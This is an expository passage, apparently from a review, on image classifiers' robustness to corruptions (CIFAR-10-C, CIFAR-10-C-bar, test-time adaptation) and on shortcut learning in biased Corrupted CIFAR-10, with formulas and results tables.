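Noise training raised accuracy by about 25 points on shot noise and lowered it by about 25 on contrast, and average accuracy rose by 5.6 points. Yin and colleagues also calculated a mean corruption error relative to the standard network, whose score is set at 100. The noise-trained network scored 98, almost no change, because its error on fog had nearly tripled from a low base, and this measure gives such increases a lot of weight. Adversarial training gave higher average accuracy than the standard network (81% against 77%) but a worse mean corruption error (108).

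More direct tests support the frequency account. When Yin and colleagues added noise restricted to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. With high-frequency noise, the noise-trained network did far better. They also trained a network that first filtered high frequencies out of every image. The filter raised accuracy from 73% to 92% on pixelated images but lowered it from 82% to 69% on low-contrast ones.

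The frequency account fails for fog. Yin and colleagues trained on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, and accuracy on fog fell at every severity, from 74% to 46% at the highest severity. If frequency were all that mattered, this training should have helped. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which hold most of a photograph's content. Another likely reason is that random noise with fog's frequencies doesn't look like fog, because its waves line up differently.

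Frequency remains a partial explanation in later studies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training*, studied networks that keep only some of their connections and repeatedly replace the weakest ones during training. These networks were often more robust than fully connected versions, mainly against high-frequency noise. In one ImageNet-C test, accuracy under the strongest impulse and Gaussian noise rose by nearly a quarter of its original value. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the sparse networks relying more on low frequencies.

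Yin and colleagues addressed the trade-off with more varied data augmentation. AutoAugment, which its designers had tuned only for clean accuracy, beat the standard network on every corruption except pixelation. Its error was 14%, while *AugMix* reports 24% for AutoAugment on a Wide ResNet, but the two experiments are not directly comparable. Yin and colleagues used a different Wide ResNet and a slightly different set of corruptions, and they removed only the brightness and contrast operations from AutoAugment, whereas *AugMix* also removed colour, sharpness and Cutout. Small decisions about which operations are too similar to the test corruptions can evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

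In the same paper, Yin and colleagues trained networks on all the corruptions they could apply except one, then tested them on the one they had left out. Training on similar corruptions helped considerably with shot noise, where accuracy rose from 68% to 93% after training that included speckle and impulse noise. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, and accuracy on brightness fell slightly.

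### CIFAR-10-C-bar: corruptions unlike the originals

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found a way to measure this resemblance. They began with a small experiment on motion blur, training networks on images made by overlaying several altered copies of each photograph, as AugMix does. Blur was not one of the alterations, but networks trained with geometric operations, such as shifting, did much better on blurred photographs than a standard network. Colour operations didn't help. A stack of slightly shifted copies looks like motion blur, so the training images had contained something like it.

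To measure the resemblance, Mintun and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and recorded how much an operation $t$ changes the values in its last hidden layer, averaged over many images. This gives each operation a position $f(t)$ in a space where operations with similar visual effects should lie close together. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\|$$

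where $\mathbb{A}$ is a large sample of the alterations the method produces (100,000 in their experiments) and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption. The formula uses the nearest alteration instead of the average one because a few close examples are enough. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

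They then trained networks with each of the 512 subsets of nine basic operations. For twelve of the fifteen corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the distance and the error had a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary photographs that the measure doesn't capture it.

If resemblance drives the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that resemble neither the augmentations nor the original benchmark. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide parts of the image. They kept the ten furthest from CIFAR-10-C in their feature space and set the severities so that the new set would be about as hard for a standard network as the old one. They named this set CIFAR-10-C-bar, usually written with a bar over the final C. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at how any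 augmentation method performed.

The last column below gives the share of each method's improvement over standard training that survived on the new set:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | CIFAR-10-C-bar error (%) | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.0 | 27.1 | |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 80% |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 70% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 33% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to a random square of each photograph, beat AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C but did worse than AutoAugment on the new set. Its results varied even more across individual corruptions. It cut the error from 43% to 9% on a new type of noise, but raised it from 43% to 60% on a distortion that imitates the colour fringes of a poor lens.

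Mintun and colleagues checked whether the new corruptions are simply harder for any robust network. They tested five ImageNet models that don't get their robustness mainly from augmentation, and found no consistent drop between ImageNet-C and an equivalent new set. Still, the new corruptions were chosen to be unlike the old ones, which makes them a deliberately demanding test, and nobody has shown that they are closer than those in CIFAR-10-C to the damage real photographs suffer.

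The results count against the strong version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's claim, since two methods can swap ranks when the corruptions change. But they support a weaker version, because every method kept some of its gain and the broadest ones kept most of it. Mintun and colleagues compare the augmentations to a training set and the corruptions to a test set. By that comparison, fifteen corruptions are a very small test set, and researchers who tune their methods on them need to test on corruptions they haven't used.

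### Photographs that nobody altered

The corruptions in CIFAR-10-C-bar, like those in CIFAR-10-C, are generated by computer. Researchers hope that robustness to them will also help with natural differences between images. They have tested this mainly on ImageNet, which has several natural test sets to compare.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Like the relative mCE, their measure, effective robustness, is meant to separate robustness from general accuracy. It compares a model's accuracy on a shifted test with what its standard accuracy would predict:

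$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ is a curve fitted to 78 models trained without any attempt to make them robust. A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

The main natural test was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. Accuracy on the old test predicted accuracy on the new one almost perfectly. Several models had high effective robustness to corruptions, but this had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Larger and more varied training sets were the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and their gains were small and unreliable. At best, they reduced the drop on ImageNetV2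 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the conclusion with new test sets. One has 1,000 blurry photographs from the website Flickr. Another, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. They also introduced an augmentation method, DeepAugment, which passes photographs through an image-processing network after randomly altering that network's internal values. They combined it with AugMix on a ResNet-50:

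| Test set | Standard error (%) | DeepAugment and AugMix error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial blurs in ImageNet-C | 65 | 45 |
| Real blurry photographs | 58.7 | 51.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 63.9 | 53.2 |

On undamaged photographs of the same 200 classes as ImageNet-R, the error hardly changed (7.9% to 8.0%), so general accuracy can't explain the improvement on the renditions. Every approach that helped with ImageNet-C also helped with the real blurry photographs, but an improvement of 20 points on artificial blur came with an improvement of only 7 points on real blur.

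The methods helped little with other shifts. Networks trained on North American shopfronts misclassified 27% of new shopfronts from the same region and 57% of French ones. AugMix lowered the French error by about one percentage point, and DeepAugment raised it by more than two. On clothing photographs with a different viewpoint, zoom or object size, no method helped much more than its higher accuracy on ordinary images would explain.

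The two papers' measurements conflict less than their conclusions do. Taori and colleagues also tested the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix on ImageNet-R, and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points. The papers differ mainly over which natural shift to treat as typical. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs with no particular blur or noise, so training against corruptions has little to correct there. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a reanalysis that attributes much of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to how its makers selected the photographs. Renditions and blurry photographs, however, differ from the training images in texture and sharpness, which augmentation also changes. Mintun and colleagues likewise proposed that gains transfer to natural shifts that look like the artificial ones. They didn't test this on natural photographs, but it fits the pattern of successes and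 failures well.

The case is somewhat weaker for CIFAR-10-C, because none of these experiments on natural shifts used networks trained on CIFAR-10, and their photographs were larger. A better CIFAR-10-C score is reasonable evidence that a network will do better on noisy, blurred or compressed photographs of the same kinds of object, but poor evidence that it will do better on photographs taken in new places, taken from new viewpoints or chosen in new ways.

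### Adapting to the test images

Augmentation prepares a network in advance and then leaves it alone. Test-time adaptation changes the network while it is classifying the corrupted images, without using their labels. The simplest version relies on batch normalisation, a step in many networks that puts internal values on a common scale:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $z$ is one value of an internal feature, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are that feature's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are numbers learned in training. At test time a network normally uses the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ it saved from the training images. Suppose a feature that responds to fine edges has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on clean photographs, and noise raises its mean to 2. An average value for a noisy photograph is then normalized to +2, as if the photograph had unusually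 strong edges. BN-adapt instead recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the noisy images and changes nothing else, so the same value becomes 0.

TENT, introduced in *Tent* (2020), goes further and adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the network's predictions more decisive. It does so by minimising their entropy:

$$H(\hat{y}) = -\sum_c p(\hat{y}_c)\log p(\hat{y}_c)$$

where $p(\hat{y}_c)$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. A split of 60% frog and 40% bird has an entropy of 0.67, and a split of 95% and 5% has 0.20. No label enters the formula, so TENT can run on any images. For the same reason, it rewards a confident wrong answer as much as a confident right one.

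Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested these methods on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. They started with a standard Wide ResNet trained on clean photographs. Its accuracy, averaged over the fifteen corruptions, was:

| Severity | No adaptation (%) | BN-adapt (%) | TENT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
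| 2 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| 4 | 67.6 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 |

Over all severities, TENT raised accuracy by 13.3 points and BN-adapt by 12.2, so recalculating two statistics per feature provides nearly all the benefit. Accuracy rose by 26 to 28 points on noise corruptions and by about 5 on weather corruptions, partly because the unadapted network already handled weather fairly well. Each method reduced accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, all of them mild, such as slight fog or extra brightness, where the network was already at least 90% accurate.

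An adapted network's score measures something different from a fixed network's. AugMix's score estimates how well a network will classify a photograph with a corruption it wasn't trained on. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's test, the network received 200 photographs at a time, all with the same corruption at the same severity, and adjusted to them before the next batch. Their score therefore measures how well the network can adjust to a corruption given plenty of examples. That is useful for a camera with a permanently dirty lens, but not for someone who submits a single blurred photograph, because the network then has no batch to adjust to. Adaptation doesn't use the photographs' labels, but it does use the test corruptions to change the network, which the 2019 rule was meant to prevent.

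The result also depends on what else is in the batch. CIFAR-10-C has equal numbers of every class, so the statistics of a random batch of 200 reflect the corruption more than the objects. If all 200 photographs were of frogs, the statistics would reflect frogs as well as blur. Changing test conditions can also make adaptation fail. *BP-TTA* (2026), which studies adaptation in such settings, reports errors of 82% to 89% for TENT on four networks, close to the 90% of random guessing, and 16% to 22% for its own method. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse when they ran TENT through 256 consecutive batches with six alternating corruptions, so whether TENT collapses depends on the stream of images.

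Papers on adaptation usually report only severity 5, as *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026) does for CLIP, a model trained on images and text. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) surveys methods that keep adapting as the corruption changes. It lists an error of 43.5% without adaptation, the same as Guha Majumdar and Saha's network at severity 5. The lowest error in the survey is 13.9% for a convolutional network and 12.6% overall, the latter from a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches.

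The starting network can matter more than the adaptation. *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) reports that its method raised a ResNet-18 from 54.4% to 79.4% accuracy at severity 5. A small pretrained transformer in the same comparison scored 80.3% before adaptation and 88.8% after.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

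Among fixed networks, the highest CIFAR-10-C score comes from Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. Their Wide ResNet classified 93.54% of the corrupted images correctly, averaged over the fifteen corruptions and five severities. The previous leader on RobustBench was NoisyMix, which combines AugMix with noise and with blends of different photographs. The table sets both beside the 2019 results for a ResNeXt, one of the four networks in the AugMix comparison:

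| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2019 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 |
| AugMix, 2019 | 95.8 | 89.1 | 6.7 |
| NoisyMix, RobustBench entry | 96.7 | 92.8 | 4.0 |
| Siedel and colleagues, 2025 | 97.0 | 93.5 | 3.5 |

Siedel and colleagues added computer-generated photographs to the training set and restyled some of the images as paintings, which changes texture but keeps shape. They also applied random colour and geometric operations, hid parts of images, and added patches of noise, excluding the types of noise in the test sets. In their shorter training runs, those three methods reached 91.7% without the generated or restyled images. Adding only generated photographs gave 72.8%, against 71.6% for standard training. Each result is the best of three runs, which slightly exaggerates small differences.

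The 2025 network still gets about 48,000 of the 750,000 corrupted images wrong, but it also misclassifies 3% of clean photographs. If corruption had no effect on it, its score would rise by only 3.5 points. That leaves little room to compare new methods, especially since changing the list of permitted operations can shift a score by more than that.

Siedel and colleagues report that the same network reaches 88.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C-bar. Its error there is nearly twice its error on CIFAR-10-C, even though standard training does about equally well on both. Four years after Mintun and colleagues' warning, the best methods still do better on the corruptions that researchers have been working on since 2019. Most of the gain carries over, however, as the network is 22 points better than Siedel and colleagues' standard network on CIFAR-10-C and 18 points better on CIFAR-10-C-bar.

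*DINOv3* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model pretrained on unlabeled images. With a simple classifier trained on top, it was the most robust to corruption of the models compared on ImageNet-C. It also improved substantially on its predecessor on renditions and on objects photographed in unusual settings. These results agree with Taori and colleagues' finding that large, varied training sets help most broadly. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) applies DINOv3 to CIFAR-10-C, but with only five corruptions at three severities, and in some tests the classifier also trains on corrupted images. Neither paper's results can be ranked against the 93.54%.

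It is also hard to know which corruptions are new to such a model. Hendrycks and Dietterich could assume that a network trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 had seen little heavy noise or compression, but large collections of web images may contain plenty of both. Hendrycks and colleagues had this problem with a network pretrained on a billion Instagram images. Its error on ImageNet-R fell from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram contains many paintings and drawings, so they couldn't tell whether the renditions in ImageNet-R were a distribution shift for that network.

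## 2020: training images whose corruption predicts the class

In the training sets used for the scores in the previous section, noise and blur, if present, do not predict the class. Nam and colleagues changed this in their version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, which pairs each class with a corruption.

### Pairing ten classes with ten corruptions

The construction starts with ten corruptions, one for each class. If $g(y)$ is the corruption paired with class $y$, a training photograph of that class receives corruption $c$ with probability

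$$p(c \mid y) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } c = g(y) \\[4pt] \dfrac{1-r}{9} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the alignment ratio. The second line spreads the exceptions evenly over the other nine corruptions. Suppose again that blur goes with frogs. At a ratio of 99%, only 50 training frogs aren't blurred, which leaves five or six for each of the other corruptions.

| Alignment ratio | Aligned images per class | Conflicting images per class | Conflicting images per class and corruption | Conflicting images in the training set |
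|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4,750 | 250 | about 28 | 2,500 |
| 98% | 4,900 | 100 | about 11 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 4,950 | 50 | 5 or 6 | 500 |
| 99.5% | 4,975 | 25 | 2 or 3 | 250 |

Nam and colleagues built two datasets this way, with different corruptions:

- weather and digital: snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, spatter, elastic transformation, JPEG compression, pixelation and saturation
- noise and blur: Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise; Gaussian, defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur; and "original", which leaves the photograph alone

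Together the lists use all nineteen corruptions from 2019, including the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning. For the class paired with "original", a model can use the lack of corruption as the shortcut.

Later papers use the same name for datasets built differently. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* draws ten corruptions at random from the twenty, and calls the two original lists Type 0 and Type 1. In *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the exceptions a random corruption. They don't specify whether this can be the class's own corruption. If it can, a nominal ratio of 95% is actually 95.5%.

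### Scoring a network that recognises only the corruption

Nam and colleagues test on 10,000 images in which the class and the corruption are unrelated. Each of the 100 combinations has 100 images, so there are 100 blurred frogs, 100 frogs in fog, 100 blurred trucks and so on. A test set drawn in the same way as the training set would not show whether a network relies on the corruption, because at 99% alignment a network that recognised only the corruption would score 99%.

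In this unbiased test set, 1,000 images are bias-aligned and 9,000 are bias-conflicting. A network that perfectly recognises the corruption and always answers with the paired class gets all of the aligned images right and all of the conflicting ones wrong, so it scores 10%. More generally, for any network,

$$A_{\text{unbiased}} = 0.1\,A_{\text{aligned}} + 0.9\,A_{\text{conflicting}}$$

The weights come from the number of classes and don't depend on the alignment ratio in training.

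A score of 10% is ambiguous, because random guessing gives the same result. The accuracy on conflicting images alone separates the two cases. A guesser still gets 10% of them right, while a network that perfectly follows the corruption gets none. Nam and colleagues report this second accuracy as well, and together the two give the accuracy on aligned images, which they don't list:

$$A_{\text{aligned}} = 10\,A_{\text{unbiased}} - 9\,A_{\text{conflicting}}$$

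This calculation magnifies small errors. If the accuracy on conflicting images is off by one point, the result is off by nine.

### What ordinary training learns

The network in these experiments was a ResNet-20, a small 20-layer relative of the ResNet-50. Nam and colleagues trained it for 200 passes over the data with random crops and mirroring, and averaged three runs. Ordinary training, with no step against the shortcut, gave these accuracies:

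| Alignment ratio | Weather and digital, unbiased test (%) | Weather and digital, conflicting only (%) | Noise and blur, unbiased test (%) | Noise and blur, conflicting only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45.24 | 39.42 | 41.27 | 34.97 |
| 98% | 30.21 | 22.65 | 28.29 | 20.52 |
| 99% | 22.72 | 14.24 | 20.71 | 12.11 |
| 99.5% | 17.93 | 10.50 | 17.37 | 10.01 |

When the same network was trained on images whose corruption was unrelated to the class, it reached 80.00% on the weather and digital images and 79.65% on the noise and blur images. Because those training images had the same kinds of corruption, the 57-point drop from 80.00% to 22.72% at 99% alignment comes from the correlation between corruption and class, not from the corruptions themselves.

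The identity gives the network's accuracy on aligned images. For the weather and digital images at 99% alignment, this is $10 \times 22.72 - 9 \times 14.24$, or about 99%. Of the 10,000 test images, the network correctly classifies about 990 of the 1,000 aligned ones but only about 1,280 of the 9,000 conflicting ones. On a test set with the same 99% alignment as the training set, it would score about 98% and appear much better than the network trained without the shortcut.

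The figures at 99.5% are less consistent. They imply about 85% accuracy on aligned images for both datasets, although the shortcut is more reliable than at 99%. The paper doesn't comment on this. An error of less than two points in the accuracy on conflicting images could explain it, so the implied figure is not good evidence that the network relied less on the corruption.

Raising the alignment ratio changes two things at once. The corruption becomes a better predictor, and the network has fewer exceptions from which to learn what the objects look like under other corruptions. An experiment in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* partly separates these effects. Networks train on small batches of images, in this case 256 at a time. The experiment varied the share of conflicting images in each batch independently of how many different ones there were to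 choose from:

| Source of conflicting images | Share of each batch | Accuracy on the unbiased test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 99%-aligned training set | 1% | 23.98 |
| 99%-aligned training set | 50% | 33.08 |
| 95%-aligned training set | 1% | 36.66 |
| 95%-aligned training set | 50% | 46.99 |

Accuracy rose by about 9 points when the network saw the same few exceptions far more often, and by almost 13 when exceptions stayed rare but came from a pool five times as large. The paper concludes that variety matters more than frequency, because a network can memorise a few exceptions without learning what the class has in common. However, the difference between the two gains is modest, and doing both worked best. Even when half of every batch contradicted the shortcut, accuracy stayed below 50%.

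These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Nam and colleagues, because the paper used its own random selection of corruptions and a larger network, a ResNet-18. With ordinary training, its network scored 39.42%, 30.06%, 25.82% and 23.08% as alignment rose from 95% to 99.5%. This was lower than Nam and colleagues' ResNet-20 scored on weather and digital corruptions at 95% alignment, but higher at 99.5%. A difference of a few points between two papers' baselines on "Corrupted CIFAR-10" may be due only to the choice of corruptions and network.

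### Swapping the object and the corruption

In the training set, the object in an image and the corruption applied to it are correlated, so either can be used to predict the other. Nam and colleagues also reversed the task by keeping the biased training set but training the network to name the corruption, which made the object the potential shortcut. A network that relied on the object would label a frog in fog as "blur", because most frogs in the training set were blurred.

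At 99% alignment, the results on the unbiased test set were:

| Corruptions | Property to predict | Biased training (%) | Unbiased training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and digital | Object | 22.72 | 80.00 |
| Weather and digital | Corruption | 98.34 | 99.62 |
| Noise and blur | Corruption | 98.64 | 99.80 |

The correlation lowered accuracy at naming the object by 57 points, but lowered accuracy at naming the corruption by little more than one. Colored MNIST, the paper's dataset of coloured digits, showed the same pattern. Accuracy at naming the digit fell from 96.41% to 50.34%, while accuracy at naming the colour stayed at almost 100%.

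Nam and colleagues call a correlation "malignant" if training on it lowers accuracy on the unbiased test set, and "benign" if it doesn't. They infer that a shortcut does harm only when it is easier to learn than the property the network is supposed to predict. After unbiased training, the network recognised the corruption almost perfectly but the object only four times in five, which gives this inference some independent support. Without these accuracies, the argument would be circular, because the harm would be the only evidence that the shortcut was easier to learn.

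When the network had to name a weather or digital corruption, biased training more than quadrupled its error rate, from 0.38% to 1.66%. It was still nearly always right, but the object evidently had some influence, so the bias was not completely "benign". The experiment compares only two properties of very unequal difficulty, so it can't show what happens when the shortcut and the target are about equally hard.

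### Why the network learns the corruption first

The second piece of evidence is the order in which the network learns. Nam and colleagues tracked the training loss separately for aligned and conflicting images. The loss is higher when the network gives less probability to the correct label. When the corruption was the shortcut, the loss on aligned images quickly fell to nearly zero. The loss on conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only after the network had almost finished learning the aligned ones.

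A short calculation shows why this happens. The usual loss for one image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. At the start, a network that divides its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.30, on every image. Now suppose it has learned to recognise the corruption and nothing else. At 99% alignment, its best strategy is to give 99% to the paired class and about 0.11% to each of the others:

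| Images | Share of training set | Loss at the start | Loss after learning only the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 99% | 2.30 | 0.01 |
| Conflicting | 1% | 2.30 | 6.80 |
| All | 100% | 2.30 | 0.08 |

The shortcut removes about 97% of the average loss, even though it triples the loss on conflicting images. Those images then account for most of the remaining loss. To reduce it further, the network has to recognise objects or memorise the 500 conflicting images, and memorising them does not help it classify new photographs.

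Nam and colleagues compare this with earlier experiments on wrongly labelled data, in which networks fitted common patterns first and random labels later. If a network has learned to predict "bird" from fog, the label on a foggy image of a frog contradicts its prediction, just as the wrong label on an image of a bird would.

The rarity of conflicting images cannot fully explain why they are learned late. The reversed task used the same mixture of images, with exceptions just as rare, but its two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

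Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap using SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains a network without labels to represent two randomly altered copies of the same photograph similarly and different photographs differently. On a version of biased Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 95% alignment, the representations of the two copies became similar faster for aligned images than for conflicting ones. Class labels can't have caused this gap, but the rarity of conflicting images may have contributed, because aligned images outnumbered them by about nineteen to one.

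### Shortcuts that aren't easier

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, argue that a network can rely on a shortcut even when the intended feature is simple and always predicts the class correctly. They studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, on two-class tasks. The shortcut was a feature equal to +1 or −1 that usually, but not always, matched the class.

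One of the mechanisms they found is geometric. Consider the classifier with the smallest weights that still puts every training image on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. In their experiments, the weights needed to separate the classes by the objects alone grew with the number of images, presumably because a larger collection contains more difficult cases. The classifier can avoid that cost by using the shortcut for the aligned majority and relying on the objects only as much as the few exceptions require. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the weight on the shortcut, $w_{\text{sp}}$, then satisfies

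$$w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\min} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert}}$$

where $\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert$ is the size of the object weights needed for all the images and $\lVert w_{\min} \rVert$ is the size needed for the exceptions alone. If the second is 4% of the first, $w_{\text{sp}}$ is at least $1 - 2 \times 0.2$, or 0.6. Reversing the shortcut on an image then lowers its margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an image that had a margin of 1.

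The other mechanism is statistical and comes from gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step. If a share $p$ of the images is aligned, the first steps increase the shortcut's weight in proportion to $p - (1-p)$, which is 0.98 at 99% alignment. Later steps become smaller as the loss falls, so they correct that weight very slowly. Even on data where the shortcut's influence would eventually vanish, it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving it would require increasing the training time from, for example, a thousand units to a million.

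To test the statistical mechanism on its own, Nagarajan and colleagues drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 photographs. They began with equal numbers of images whose line matched the class and images whose line did not, then duplicated the matching ones until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new difficult cases, so the geometry stayed the same, but a ResNet trained on the duplicated set was still more vulnerable to changes in the line.

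These results qualify the rule that Nam and colleagues inferred. A shortcut can do harm without being obviously easier than the target, as long as it reduces the work needed for most images. But they don't contradict the result of the reversed task, in which the network has to name the corruption. Blur looks much the same in 5,000 photographs as in 50, so the network would probably save little work by using the object. The proofs cover only linear classifiers, and whether the same two mechanisms explain the results on biased Corrupted CIFAR-10 is an open question.

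### Stronger corruption has two effects

Nam and colleagues also varied the severity of the corruptions while keeping alignment at 99%. Ordinary training had these accuracies on the unbiased test set:

| Level | Weather and digital (%) | Noise and blur (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.37 | 32.00 |
| 2 | 29.30 | 27.62 |
| 3 | 26.44 | 22.14 |
| 4 | 22.72 | 20.71 |

They take the decline as support for their view that an easier shortcut does more harm. (They call the levels "difficulty" but are inconsistent about what becomes more difficult.) Heavy frost is easier to recognise than light frost, but it also hides more of the frog. The decline could therefore be due to the clearer shortcut, the less recognisable object, or both.

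Results from unbiased training at every level would help to separate them by showing how recognisable the objects still were. The paper reports this only for the strongest level, level 4, where the network reached 80.00% on the weather and digital images. Accuracy after unbiased training can't have exceeded 100% at level 1, so it fell by at most a fifth between levels 1 and 4. Accuracy after biased training fell by more than a third, from 35.37% to 22.72%. The loss of detail could explain this whole decline only if it hurt the biased network disproportionately, which is possible because that network has only 500 conflicting images to learn from.

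Colored MNIST avoids the problem, because its colours can be made more or less consistent without damaging the digits. Each digit is paired with an average colour, and Nam and colleagues varied how much the colours of individual images differed from it. Accuracy stayed between 49.7% and 51.0% across a tenfold change in that spread. The one comparison that kept the object intact therefore doesn't clearly support the severity experiment. The clarity of a shortcut may still matter, since even the most variable colours may have been easy to tell apart.

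### Which corruptions are textures

The term "texture bias" covers twenty conditions that leave quite different traces:

| Main effect on the image | Weather and digital | Noise and blur |
|---|---|---|
| Adds specks, streaks or crystals | snow, frost, spatter | Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise |
| Adds blocks | pixelation, JPEG compression | |
| Removes fine detail | | Gaussian, defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur |
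| Changes colour or intensity throughout | brightness, contrast, saturation | |
| Other | fog, elastic transformation | original |

The grouping is approximate. Pixelation also removes detail, and fog both lowers contrast and adds a cloudy pattern.

The specks, streaks and crystals in the first row fit the term best, and brightness, contrast and saturation fit it worst. A network could detect those three from simple statistics, such as the average pixel intensity, the spread of pixel values and the vividness of the colours, even if shuffling the pixels had destroyed every pattern. Elastic transformation differs from both groups because it bends the object's outlines.

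The two datasets gave nearly the same result at 99% alignment, 22.72% and 20.71%, although the noise and blur list contains no general change of colour or intensity. Ordinary training is therefore vulnerable to more than one kind of corruption. But both figures are averages over ten corruptions, so they would not show whether a network relied on frost almost every time and on brightness much less often. A low score is therefore not evidence that a network relies more on texture than on shape.

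Using similar corruptions does not stop the network from using the shortcut either. The noise and blur list has four kinds of noise and five kinds of blur, and a person would struggle to tell many of them apart in a photograph 32 pixels wide. After unbiased training, the ResNet-20 still identified the correct corruption 99.80% of the time.

*Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations* (Ngweta, Maity and colleagues, 2023) compared individual corruptions more directly. It used four versions of CIFAR-10, one each for rotation, contrast, blur and saturation. Each version altered a share $\alpha$ of the training images from the first five classes and a share $1-\alpha$ from the other five, and reversed the shares in the test set. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the alteration does not predict the class. At $\alpha = 1$, it predicts which half of the classes a training image belongs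 to, but not which of the five classes in that half.

They trained only a linear classifier, using features from an existing network. Rotation did the most harm, and blur was the hardest alteration to detect in the features. With features from a network trained on ImageNet, the highest correlation between any single feature and the alteration was 0.32 for blur, 0.49 for contrast, 0.64 for saturation and 0.75 for rotation. With SimCLR features, the correlations for contrast and saturation fell to 0.09 and 0.12. How easily a classifier can use a corruption as a shortcut therefore depends on both the corruption and the features the classifier starts with.

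Blur may be a stronger shortcut for the ResNet-20 because it learned its features from the biased images. A network trained from scratch on blurred frogs can learn to detect blur, whereas a linear classifier can make little use of blur if its features come from a network that has already learned to ignore it.

### Coloured lines and fixed patterns

Nagarajan and colleagues drew coloured lines that leave most of the object intact, so they largely avoid the confound in the severity experiment. When the line's colour predicted the class in training but not in testing, a ResNet's accuracy dropped by about 10 points or more. The drop on biased Corrupted CIFAR-10 was much larger, at 57 points, but the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the type of mark.

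In another test, they added a line to every image regardless of class and made it brighter at test time, as a faulty camera might. Accuracy fell by at least 27 points, even though the line didn't indicate the class. So a drop in accuracy when a mark changes doesn't by itself prove that the network used the mark as a shortcut.

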